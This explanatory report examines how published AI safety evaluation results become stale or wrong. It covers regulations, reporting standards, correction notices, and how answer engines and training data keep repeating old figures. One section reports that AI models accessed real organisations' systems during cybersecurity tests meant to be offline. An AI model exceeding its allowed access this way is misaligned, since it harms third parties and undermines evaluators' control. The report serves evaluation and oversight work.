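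- **OpenAI.** Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if they make the earlier reports on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applicable. A much weaker filter could meet that description. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so these terms may not last.
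- **Google DeepMind.** Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework defines its thresholds as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk "absent mitigation measures". By this definition, a filter change can never move a model across a threshold. A better test can, if it reveals an ability that earlier tests missed.

A capability threshold therefore works better for the improved test than for the filter change. A rise in harmful replies from 2% to 6% might not cross any threshold if the additional replies contain nothing dangerous enough.

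Parts of these policies state intentions rather than duties. xAI, for example, describes metrics and procedures that it "may utilize". OpenAI, by contrast, commits to not deploying High-capability models until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, although OpenAI itself judges what is sufficient.

SB 53 can turn such promises into legal duties, because a large developer must "implement" and "comply with" the framework it publishes under the law. If Model X's developer promises in that framework to retest after every filter change, skipping a retest would break the law. A developer can limit these duties by promising less. It can also amend its framework later, if it publishes the change and its reasons on time.

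### The rules compared

Abraham and Bucknall criticise governance frameworks for using words such as "material" and "substantial" without clearly defining when a company must disclose a change or re-evaluate a model. They also argue that most obligations concern the model itself, although many changes are made to the filters, prompts and routing around it. The EU Code partly avoids the second problem by treating a model with different safeguards as a different version, but its glossary does not define "material".

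Vague wording has some advantages over a fixed limit, which wouldn't suit every kind of harm and which companies could avoid by keeping each change just below it. But vague wording usually lets the company that made the change be the first to decide whether it counts, and outsiders may never learn that there was a decision to make.

The table covers rules and policies already in effect. The company policies are the versions that METR surveyed in December 2025.

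| Rule | Trigger | Fixed interval | Who must be told | Terms left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | None in particular, since assessment is continuous | None | AI Office, which can request the documentation | "Key decisions", in the Commission's guidelines |
| EU Code of Practice | Something "materially" undermines the justification for accepting the risks | 6 months for the most capable models, with exemptions; 12 months for the framework | AI Office, within 5 business days of confirming an update | "Materially" |
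| EU guidelines on modifications by other companies | Modification uses over a third of the original training compute | None | AI Office, which can request the documentation, and companies that build on the model | "Significant change", apart from the compute criterion |
| California's SB 53 | Deployment of a new or "substantially modified" model; "material modification" of a large developer's framework | Yearly review of the framework | The public, by the time of deployment, or within 30 days for the framework | "Material modification"; large developers explain how they apply "substantially modified" |
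| New York City's Local Law 144 | Use of a hiring tool without a bias audit from the past year | 1 year | The public, through a summary of the audit | None for changes, because only the date counts |
| Company policies | Usually, a model reaches a capability threshold | Varies by company | Varies by company | Often the adequacy of safeguards, as in "sufficiently minimize" |

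## How to tell readers that a result is out of date

Few of these rules require anyone to tell the public that a safety figure no longer holds. Most readers will find out only if the evaluator puts a notice on the page where the figure appears.

### What a results page has to show

A reader needs eight facts to judge whether the Model X result still applies. The entries show how the page would look after the 10 June review if nothing had changed since March.

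| Field | Entry for Model X | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|---|
| Test date | 10 March 2026 | Look up what the developer has changed since the test |
| Publication date | 24 March 2026 | Work out who could have relied on the figure if it turns out to be wrong |
| Last review | 10 June 2026, without a retest | See how long it is since anyone checked |
| Tool version | 1.2, with the grader's own snapshot | Compare the figure only with others from the same version |
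| Snapshot | `model-x-20260202` | Tell whether they use the same model |
| Access route | Developer's API, default filters, no system prompt | Tell whether they use it in the same way |
| Status | Current for this snapshot through the API | Know whether the evaluator still stands behind the figure |
| Reason for the status | No announced change to weights, filters or routing, and no alarm in the monthly samples | Disagree with the status |

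The last field matters because calling a result "current" is a judgement. A reader who thinks 200 requests a month are too few to be reassuring can treat the result as out of date, even if the evaluator calls it current.

Other proposals contain most of these fields. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), which describes a way to profile model behavior, asks for the version of the test battery, the measurement date and a comparison with earlier profiles. *AgentStripes* (2026), a rating scheme for AI agents, requires each rating to include the date, the versions of the method and the judge model, and whether the assessor was the developer, a user or an independent party. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) asks for six things to be reported for every agent evaluation, including the exact endpoint and the stored traces. It doesn't ask for the test date, even though a provider can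 change the filters behind an endpoint while the endpoint stays the same.

### Why a single "last updated" date misleads

Suppose someone corrects a spelling mistake on the Model X page, and the only date on the page becomes "Last updated: 5 September 2026". A reader would mistake a test from March for a new one. The same line could also mean that the evaluator had reviewed the result, regraded the old replies or tested the model again. Only the last of these would provide new evidence about the model. Conversely, if the evaluator reviews the page in June and finds nothing to edit, the date stays in March and the page looks abandoned.

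*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format for evaluation results and a collection of more than 200,000 of them. The format requires the time when the record was created, but the time of the test is optional. About 71% of the runs in the collection came through alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers, and papers often leave out the test date. A record created in June 2026 from a 2024 paper may therefore carry only a 2026 date. Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records to avoid losing old results, but that reason doesn't apply to evaluators who ran the test themselves.

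### Iacono's six practices

Iacono proposes six practices for authors of papers about generative AI:

1. *Say what kind of claim it is.* Authors classify their main claim by how far it should reach beyond the test, from an observation at one point in time to a finding that should outlast one generation of models.
2. *Publish Model Facts.* These include the exact model, provider, access route, region, test dates, system prompt, sampling settings, reasoning effort, tools, number of repetitions and judge model.
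3. *Add a frontier note when a journal accepts the paper.* The note lists new models and system changes since data collection ended, and says which conclusions they might affect. It is useful even if nobody can repeat the experiment.
4. *Plan a sentinel bridge.* If a claim matters a great deal and is likely to change, authors choose a small set of cases in advance to run on a successor model, such as difficult or safety-critical ones.
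5. *Keep the original analysis.* Authors publish updates as dated versions, including those that weaken or reverse the conclusion.
6. *Name a trigger for the next update, and use dated wording.* Iacono's pattern is "snapshot X, run on date Y, achieved Z under configuration C".

A sentinel bridge, unlike a bridge run, tests a new model on old cases. Because those cases are hand-picked, it can't give a new value for a rate such as the 2%.

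Iacono also provides a template for a *model-currency statement*, which condenses the practices into a paragraph. For Model X on 10 June it could read:

> We ran this test on 10 March 2026 on `model-x-20260202`, through the developer's API, with default filters and no system prompt. Our central claim is about how that deployed system behaves under those conditions. Since the test, the developer has announced no successor and no change to the weights, filters or routing. We have not repeated the full test. The result expires on 10 September 2026 unless we retest it first, and we will review it sooner if the developer announces such a change.

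Iacono's paper gives 17 July 2026 as the end of data collection, names two Google models that had appeared by 27 July, and explains that they don't change any of the calculations. The next review is due by 17 July 2027. Iacono also lists what nobody recorded about the chatbot used in the research, including its exact version and default settings. Evaluators could do the same, because a blank field might mean either "none" or "unknown".

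The practices suit papers better than web pages. A journal accepts a paper once, so the frontier note can carry the acceptance date, but somebody has to keep updating the note on a results page, which can stay online for years. Nobody has yet tested whether the practices help readers draw better conclusions.

### What the reporting standards ask for

*EVALUATION CARDS*, by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), presents cards that combine records from Every Eval Ever with information about the benchmarks and models. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), presents a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

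| | Iacono's practices | Evaluation Cards | Every Eval Ever | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact model and full configuration | One standard identifier per model | Model identifier, and the platform where known | Exact versions, and whether they match the deployed one |
| Tool version | Judge model and settings | Warning where set-ups differ | Name and version of the evaluation software | Grader model, and changes to a benchmark's usual method |
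| Status after publication | Frontier note and dated updates | Optional status for the model or benchmark | Proposed flags for superseded, retracted and disputed records | No criterion |
| Re-evaluation | Trigger or review date | A category for later use and maintenance | No duty, but each new run gets its own record | No criterion |

STREAM is the strictest of these about the model version. A report must specify which versions the developer tested, whether any of them was identical to the released one, and which safeguards were active. To get full credit, a developer that tested only an earlier version must estimate how far that version's capabilities differ from those of the released model. But STREAM applies to a single document at the time of publication, so a model report could meet all 28 criteria and still be useless as a guide to the model a year later.

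Evaluation Cards have a field for later changes, where developers can say whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, deprecated or superseded. The field is voluntary, and the card omits it if it is blank, so a reader can't tell a current benchmark from one whose owner has stopped paying attention to it. The field also describes the model or benchmark, not the result. If a scoring bug had produced the 2%, the card could still truthfully list both Model X and the test as "maintained".

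The standard identifiers can also hide whether an evaluator called an alias or a snapshot. Reuel and colleagues give `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613` as examples of different names for the same model. Grouping them helps readers who want every result for GPT-4, but readers who need to know which name the evaluator used can't tell unless the card also shows it.

Every Eval Ever can mark an individual result as wrong. Batzner and colleagues propose that a faulty record should stay in the database with a `retracted` flag and a reason. For small mistakes, such as a typo in a model's name, someone adds a new record and links the old one to it with `superseded_by`. This report uses "superseded" differently, since a superseded result here need not contain any mistake. The proposal has no flag for a correct result that no longer describes the current system, which is the most common case for a safety figure.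 It was also untested when the paper appeared, because no one had yet disputed a record.

Readers can rarely make up for missing information by comparing sources. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs they examined. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* adds that model providers named the platform that served the model only 2% of the time.

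### What three model reports left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Merging some alternative criteria left 23. Of these, 16 were met at least in part by at least one report, and eight were met in full. Individual evaluations met fewer. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least in part, and the best-documented one in the Claude report met 11 of 23.

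None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. The most notable omissions were example questions, full details of how the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities, and the findings that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. The last two matter most to a later reader, who needs the full method to repeat the test on a successor model and needs to know which new findings would overturn the old conclusion.

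All three authors also helped write STREAM, so they were grading others by their own standard. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before publishing. The reports they assessed date from April to June 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, so their counts don't show how complete 2026 reports are.

### Overwrite, delete or keep

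If the evaluator replaces the old figure for Model X with a new one, someone who follows a link from an article that quotes 2% will find 3%, and won't know whether the journalist made a mistake, the model changed or the evaluator found an error. Replacement is the simplest course, and it shows visitors only the best available number, but it causes this confusion. Batzner and colleagues forbid changes to accepted records for a similar reason, because an edit would invalidate any analysis that used the earlier version.

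Two different scores for the same model can both be correct. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU with one evaluation framework and 48.8 with another. Every Eval Ever keeps both scores and shows which software produced each. Replacing the first score with the second would have looked like a correction or a drop in the model's ability.

Deleting the page prevents people from misreading it, but copies of the result remain in articles and slides, and their readers then have nowhere to look for a warning. Deletion also destroys evidence that stays valid after the rate goes out of date, such as the proof that the snapshot can produce the 20 harmful replies. And if evaluators could delete results freely, developers would have a reason to press them to remove embarrassing ones.

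If an old figure stays published, people may misuse it. A salesperson can quote 2% and leave out the word "superseded", and a screenshot can cut off a banner at the top of the page. The risk depends mostly on the layout. The evaluator can reduce it by putting the newest valid figure in the headline and moving the old one to a history table, with its status in the same cell as the number. A withdrawn figure should appear only in the correction, since nobody needs it for a comparison.

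Another kind of misuse justifies some deletion. A page that shows which wordings got harmful replies may help attackers, especially if people can still access the old weights, so the evaluator should remove the wordings and keep the figure. STREAM similarly lets a developer leave sensitive details out of its report if it gives them to an independent third party that publicly vouches for them.

So the default should be to keep the figure with a status, and to remove only what is dangerous in itself.

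### Charts that mix tool versions

A chart that mixes scores from two forms of a test can show a decline that didn't happen. OpenAI's report on o3 used an easier form of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. On the harder form that SecureBio recommends, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A chart that used o1's score from the easier form and o3's from the harder one would show a fall of 15 points, even though o3 did at least as well as o1 on both forms.

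Reed and colleagues provide a milder example themselves. They added human scores to a chart of Gemini's results to make it easier to interpret, but on the virology test the human experts had taken a harder version than Gemini. They explain this difference in the caption. Someone who copies the chart without it will probably overestimate Gemini.

Joining or ranking two points only when the same tool version produced both would prevent both problems. Results from different versions go in separate panels or in visibly separate series, as METR does with its two time horizon suites. If the evaluator has done bridge runs, the chart should show the models that were rerun under both versions, so that readers can see the jump that the tool caused. The version should appear next to the points, not in the caption. A chart of harmful replies would then not join or rank Model X's 2% from version 1.2 and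 Model Y's 4% from version 2.0. It would compare Model Y's 4% with Model X's 6%, which also comes from version 2.0.

### Notices of expiry and corrections

An article that reported "2% in March 2026" can stay as it is after a notice of expiry, but it needs changing after a correction, even though it gave the date.

To decide whether an old result was wrong from the start or has gone out of date, the evaluator can ask whether the figure would have been different if everyone had done their work properly at the time. If so, it was wrong from the start. An evaluator who would rather not admit a bug may prefer to call the new figure an "update", and a developer with a bad result may prefer to call it "outdated" when nothing has changed.

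Correcting a result doesn't make it more recent. If the evaluator fixes the scoring in June and recalculates the rate from replies collected in March, the new rate is still a measurement from March. The page should give June as the publication date and keep March as the test date.

A figure can need both notices. If the evaluator finds the bug after the developer has retired the snapshot, the page should show the correction first, because it affects everyone who has quoted the number.

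### Can an evaluator find every affected run?

A correction is complete only if it covers every result the fault affected. Events in 2026 showed how hard this is. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have got online, and found three incidents. These involved six runs, according to a passage from the disclosure quoted by Willison (2026), and arose from a misunderstanding between the two companies.

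That count was incomplete. In a later assessment, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an automated search by AI agents, partly to disclose the incidents quickly, and that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the much larger scan in its headline.

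Anthropic had the transcripts and strong reasons to search them carefully, but it still didn't find everything the first time. Evaluators have to do such searches when they have no reliable record of each run's conditions. A commentary in SC Media therefore recommends that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the environment, the actual network access, the targets, the model and its safeguards. Recording the intended settings would not have been enough here, because everyone intended the tests to be offline and the models were even told so in their prompts. The evaluator has to test the connection from inside the environment and log the result.

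Version numbers don't always reveal a fault either. When Batzner and colleagues repeated some tests from HELM, an evaluation framework, one test used the same files and random seed as the official run but selected different questions, because a newer version of a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows. All 1,000 question numbers matched those in the official run, but each referred to a different question. The researchers could see this because they compared a code computed from the text of each question.

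Which runs count as affected depends on the reader. For the organisations whose systems the models entered, only the handful of runs in which that happened count. For someone who relies on the test scores, every run with an open internet connection counts, even if it did no harm, because a model that can get online might look up a solution or waste time on the wrong target. Such a run didn't measure what it was described as measuring.

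These two groups also need different notices. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the incidents to internet access that was "unintentionally made available", and says the company has fixed the problem and taken the required steps to notify the affected parties. The Record reported that the post did not say whether Irregular had notified third parties, though The Record may have been describing an earlier version. It contrasted the post with an AISI report on unsanctioned activity in AISI's own tests. That report named the models, gave the number of incidents and when they were detected, and promised an independent review.

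Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all named Irregular's environment as the source of their incidents, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. When The Record asked whether the flaw had affected other clients, Irregular declined to give details because its investigation was continuing. Someone relying on another client's score could not tell from that answer whether to distrust the score.

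SC Media's commentary proposes two contract terms. One would require evaluators to notify every customer whose runs used a faulty environment, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. The other would let customers ask for their past runs to be checked against the faulty configuration. These terms would help companies that buy evaluations, but not a journalist who read the score on a website. An evaluator can write to the developer, its customers, its subscribers and the authors it knows have cited the figure. Because it can't write to everyone else, the notice on the page has to be clear to a reader with no background who arrives months later.

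### Three notices for Model X

Each of the following notices starts from the page as it stood on 10 June and supposes that only one thing has happened since.

In the first case, the developer has redirected the alias `model-x` to a newer snapshot. The status changes to "Current for `model-x-20260202`, stale for the alias `model-x`", and the evaluator adds:

> **Notice, 24 June 2026.** On 22 June the developer redirected the alias `model-x` from `model-x-20260202` to `model-x-20260615`. We are not correcting the 2.0% on this page, which comes from our test of `model-x-20260202` on 10 March. We still consider it current for customers who call that snapshot by its full name. We have not tested `model-x-20260615`, so we ask readers not to quote 2.0% as the present rate for "Model X". We plan to publish a result for the new snapshot by 31 July.

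The test date, tool version and snapshot stay the same. The page's title should change from "Model X" to the full name of the snapshot, because most people will copy the title.

In the second case, the provider of the grader is retiring it, and the evaluator has released version 1.3 of the test with a new one. The evaluator has run the new grader on the stored replies. The 2.0% now has the status "Superseded by the version 1.3 figure", and the notice reads:

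> Notice, 24 June 2026. Version 1.3 of this test uses a new grader but keeps the requests from version 1.2. We ran the new grader on the 1,000 replies we collected on 10 March. It classed 26 of them as harmful (2.6%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 3.8%), compared with 20 (2.0%) under the old grader. The difference comes from the graders, because the replies are the same. The 2.6% is comparable only with other results from version 1.3. The 2.0% remains in the history table for comparison with older results. We have not tested the model since March.

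Someone should read the replies on which the graders disagree before publishing this notice. If the old grader was only more lenient in borderline cases, the notice is right. If it passed replies that were clearly harmful by the evaluator's published definition, the 2.0% was wrong from the start and the page needs a correction.

In the third case, the evaluator has found a bug in its scoring script. The status of the 2.0% becomes "Withdrawn", and the fixed script gets its own version number, 1.2.1, so that "version 1.2" doesn't refer to two different calculations:

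> **Correction, 24 June 2026.** The rate of 2.0% we published on 24 March for `model-x-20260202` was wrong, and we have withdrawn it. Our scoring script counted replies of more than 4,000 characters as harmless without sending them to the grader. It skipped 140 of the 1,000 replies, and 15 of these were harmful. The corrected rate is 3.5% (35 of 1,000, 95% confidence interval 2.5% to 4.8%). This rate describes the model as it was on 10 March, not as it is today. The same bug was present in every version 1.2 result we published before 24 June. We list the affected runs below and are regrading them. Until we finish, we ask readers not to use version 1.2 results to compare models. We have written to the developers concerned, our subscribers and the authors who we know have cited these figures. We ask anyone who quoted 2.0% to replace it with "3.5% in March 2026".

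The request not to compare models is needed because the bug makes models that write long replies look safer. Model X's predecessor had 30 harmful replies on the same test, so Model X seemed to be a third better. If the predecessor wrote only short replies, the script skipped none of them and its 3.0% rate is correct, which would make Model X slightly worse than its predecessor.

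## How search crawlers and answer engines pass on old figures

A notice on a results page reaches only the people who visit that page. Many readers now get their figures from an *answer engine*, a search or chat system that writes an answer instead of listing pages, and few of them open the source. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of cases.

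### How "2%" loses its date

Suppose that nobody retested Model X and the result expired on 10 September. In November someone asks an answer engine how often Model X gives harmful answers. The evaluator's page has the test date in a heading and the word "Expired" in a banner. Further down is the sentence "Model X gave harmful replies to 2.0% of the requests." An engine could lose the date and the status in four steps:

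1. *Storing a copy.* A crawler, which is a program that downloads pages automatically, saved the page in August, before the banner went up. The engine uses this copy instead of downloading the page again.
2. *Cutting the copy into passages.* Software turns the page into plain text and splits it into short passages. The heading with the date ends up in one passage and the 2.0% in another.
3. *Retrieving a passage.* The engine looks for passages that resemble the question. The one about harmful replies is a good match, but the one with the date isn't, so the language model never receives it.
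4. *Rewriting the passage.* The model answers, "Model X gives harmful answers about 2% of the time." The past tense has gone, and so has the fact that these were requests written to elicit harm.

Engines differ in the details, and some give the model a whole page instead of passages. A date in the same sentence as the number will usually survive the second and third steps, because the two are likely to stay in one passage, but the model can still leave it out in the fourth.

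### How long engines keep old copies

Chen and colleagues measured the first step from outside. Between September and November 2026 they asked the search tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about pages on two websites of their own. Each page contained codes that no model could guess. They could tell from the code in an answer which version of the page the tool had used, and from the server's log whether the tool had downloaded the page again. They also asked about public counters, such as the number of blocks in a blockchain, to see how far the answers lagged.

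| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before answers reflected a change to a page | About 30 minutes | A day or more | A day or more |
| Typical lag on public counters | 1 hour | 11 hours | 8 hours |
| Checks the site's robots.txt file for access rules | No | Yes | No |
| Reads text that a script adds to the page | No | No | No |
| Other content that it misses | Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files | None found | Anything after the first 0.5 MB |

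The 30 minutes for OpenAI is a best case, because even after its tool had downloaded the new version, about 60% of the follow-up answers still came from the old one. All three companies also shared copies between customers, so a copy downloaded for one person's question could be used to answer someone else's the next day.

Publishers can use the Cache-Control header, a line sent with a page, to limit how long others may reuse a copy. It made almost no difference in these tests, except with Anthropic's tool, which from 17 October downloaded fresh copies of test pages set to `no-store`, the strictest setting. The tool still used a copy more than ten days old to answer questions about one public counter with that setting.

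A one-day delay matters little for a figure that stays valid for months, except just after a correction. A bigger problem is that part of a page may never reach the model. If the evaluator's site uses a script to display the word "Withdrawn", all three tools would read the 2.0% figure but miss that word. A citation also doesn't show that the engine has read the page. In a test on popular homepages, xAI cited the page in nearly every answer, but in 46% of answers it also reported that it couldn't read the page.

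These results may not hold for long, because Anthropic made a change during the study. Both test sites were also new, and engines may treat established sites differently.

### Figures learned in training

An answer engine doesn't always search the web. If its model answers from memory, the figure comes from the model's training data, and later edits to the source page can't change it. A future model may be trained on the corrected page, but it may also be trained on old copies and articles that quote the old figure.

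Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched a public dataset of EU legal texts for 2,082 passages that the EU had later corrected. The dataset still had the wrong wording in 95.5% of cases. A collection of scientific papers contained about 12,200 that journals had retracted, and the collection didn't mention the retraction for an estimated 79% of these.

Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about serious errors that had since been corrected, without giving them any documents. In 57% of the answers, the models gave neither the erroneous nor the corrected version. When they gave one, it was the erroneous version 45% of the time. Only one of the 295 answers stated that the model didn't know. A separate test found no sign that training on the legal dataset made a model prefer the errors, so the wrong answers may have come from elsewhere. One AI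 model did nearly all the reading and judging, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measurement software.

The closest parallel to a withdrawn safety figure is a retracted paper. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without internet access on 161 well-known retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, they wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted. The opposite mistake was rare, with at most 55 false claims of retraction among 34,070 sound articles. A model's answer that a result still stands is therefore very weak evidence, but an answer that it has been withdrawn is worth checking.

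*Dead Science Walking* (2026) summarises two earlier studies with similar results. In one, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers and never mentioned the problem. In the other, three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers.

### Outdated answers about the news

Two studies from 2025 tested how answer engines handle news, but neither measured how they handle safety scores. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judge answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants answered 30 common questions in May and June 2025, and 45% of the 2,709 answers had at least one significant problem. Problems with sources were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had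 significant problems with accuracy.

The 20% includes invented details as well as outdated answers, so it isn't a rate of outdated answers alone. As an example of outdated answers, Heise's *European Broadcasting Union* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini still named Francis as Pope in May 2025, although he had died in April.

Not counting problems with sources, 47% of answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll kept changing as news came in, while the number of hosts was fixed. A model's rate of harmful replies is more like the death toll, since it can change with every new filter.

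The assistants may have improved since. In the BBC's own two rounds of testing, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The questions also included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which few ordinary users add.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could trace a text to its source. Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025) reports that the researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave passages from them to eight tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked for each article's headline, publisher, publication date and web address. Fortune (2025) reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. According to eWeek, the error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

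These totals don't show how often the tools got the date wrong. But someone who sees "2%" in an answer and wants to know its status has to find the original page, and in early 2025 most of these tools often failed to find it even when given the exact text.

A tool that can search the web may fail to do so when it matters. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?*, a January 2026 Tow Center article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes a test by Wired in which some AI platforms gave wildly inaccurate answers about the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

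### Whether models make use of dates

Answer engines tend to cite fairly recent pages. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with Google. On consumer electronics, the median age of the pages cited was 62 to 90 days, depending on the engine, and 130 days for Google's results. On cars, it was 148 to 217 days for the engines and 493 for Google. These medians include only pages with a date that software could find, which excluded more than half of Perplexity's citations on cars.

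The age of cited sources varies with the engine and the question. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) gives median ages of 5.1 months for Claude and 8.0 months for ChatGPT. Among ChatGPT's citations that had a date, about 40% were more than a year old, and a year is twice as long as the Model X result stays valid. For Chinese-language engines, *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports median ages of 18 days for urgent questions and 101 days for the least urgent.

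A new page can contain an old figure. For example, a journalist might write in November that Model X gives harmful answers 2% of the time, using a figure from March.

A preference for recent dates can also mislead an engine. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models rank 100 passages by relevance. They then added invented dates, with the newest on the lowest-ranked passage, and had the models rank the passages again. Every model moved newer-looking passages up, and one passage moved 95 places. The average date of the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of questions. Larger models were less affected. All seven models are old by now, but if engines still behave this way, a new "last updated" date could push the Model X page up the ranking even if the only update was to mark the result as expired.

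A system can prefer new pages without detecting when an old one stops applying. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had been reversed. When they added one outdated document to medical questions that a model had answered correctly on its own, a Llama model got 30% of them wrong and a Qwen model 37%. Instructing the models to follow the document raised these error rates to 66% and 75%.

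For 50 of the reversals, the document stayed the same and only the date on which the model had to answer changed. The document was valid on one date and superseded on the other, but the models changed their answers only a little when given dates alone. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases when this information was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a table. Two smaller models improved less.

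Gracia found a similar effect from labels. When shown the original and corrected wording side by side, the five models chose the corrected one 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. When each wording carried its date and a label that practically gave the answer ("original text" or "corrigendum"), the four larger models chose correctly in 99% to 100% of cases, and the smallest in 65%.

The test date alone is therefore probably not enough. The number should also appear with its status and the date on which it stops being current. But in both experiments the models chose between two given answers. Neither experiment tested whether a model keeps the date next to the number when it summarises a page, and there seems to be no published experiment on this.

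An evaluator could run a small test of whether the date's position affects how often answer engines include it. The evaluator would publish the same results in two layouts, one with the date in the heading and one with the date in the sentence that reports the result, then count the answers that include the date. If the share were 50% for one layout and 70% for the other, about 95 independent answers per layout would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

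### Signals for machines

Publishers can also label a page with information that visitors don't normally see. Several of these signals have names that seem to fit an old safety result, but most of those have another purpose. In the table, an RFC is one of the documents that define how the Internet works, and "none known" means that no major search or answer engine appears to document acting on the signal.

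| Signal | Purpose | Who documents acting on it | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| schema.org's `datePublished`, `dateModified`, `version` and `expires` | Describe a page or other work to programs | Google, which uses the first two to estimate a page's date | Distinguish the date of a test from the dates of the page |
| `latest-version` and `successor-version` links (RFC 5829) | Lead from one version of a document to a newer one | None known | Show whether the old version was wrong |
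| Deprecation header (RFC 9745) | Warn developers to stop relying on a resource, typically an API, that may still work | None known | Show whether the data are out of date |
| Sunset header (RFC 8594) | Give the date when an address will probably stop responding | None known | Mark content as outdated |
| `unavailable_after` rule | Remove a page from search results after a set date | Google | Remove copies of the figure on other sites |
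| `nosnippet` rule | Keep a page's text out of search previews | Google, which also applies it to its AI answers | Hide an old figure without also hiding its correction |
| Canonical link (RFC 6596) | Name the preferred address when several have the same content | Google, as a strong hint | Replace an old result with a new one, because the content differs |
| llms.txt | List a site's most useful pages for language models | None known | Give a page's expiry date in a standard form |

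The Sunset header is the easiest to misuse. The Model X result expires on 10 September, but the evaluator intends to keep the page online as history, so a Sunset date of 10 September would wrongly indicate that the page was about to disappear. A Sunset header would be correct if the evaluator offered version 1.2 results through an API and planned to switch it off on 31 December. The evaluator could then immediately add a Deprecation header to tell developers to move to the version 2.0 API, and a Sunset header with the December date.

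The `unavailable_after` rule removes a page from search results after a set date, which is a reason not to use it here. After 10 September, people who searched for the result would no longer find the page that marks it as expired, but they would still find the articles that quote it. Google also documents the `data-nosnippet` attribute, which keeps part of a page out of search previews. An evaluator could put it on the history table so that previews show only the current figure.

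The schema.org vocabulary comes closest to what a safety result needs. Besides `expires`, it has `temporalCoverage` for the period the content describes, `creativeWorkStatus` for a label such as "Obsolete", and `correction`. Sites usually put these in a block of JSON-LD, a data format that browsers don't display. When Chen, Canini and colleagues hid their codes in such blocks, none of the three tools returned them. The block may still help a search engine choose pages, but the visible text has to include the same information.

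They also looked for llms.txt files on 776 popular sites, and 213 returned something at that address. OpenAI's tool could read most of the suitable files when the question included their addresses, but that doesn't show that any engine looks for the file unprompted. The tool rejected content labelled as Markdown, so an evaluator who publishes an llms.txt file should serve it as plain text.

### Blocking crawlers or staying quotable

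An evaluator who would rather have no figure quoted than a wrong one might block crawlers altogether, usually with robots.txt, the file in which a site lists what crawlers may fetch. But according to OpenAI's documentation, these rules may not apply when a user's question triggers the visit, and in the tests only Anthropic's tool requested the file. Blocking the Model X page this way would hide the correction from Claude but not from ChatGPT.

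Blocking crawlers from a page also hides any correction on it. If ten other articles quote the 2.0% without a date and only the evaluator's page has the correction, blocking that page leaves crawlers with only the uncorrected articles. A crawler that obeys robots.txt also can't read a `nosnippet` or `unavailable_after` rule on a blocked page, because it has to fetch the page to find the rule.

Some publishers have good reasons to block crawlers, such as losing readers and income to AI summaries. An evaluator who mainly wants people to have the right figure should usually leave the results page open. Raw transcripts with dangerous replies should be behind a password or kept offline, because crawlers can ignore robots.txt.

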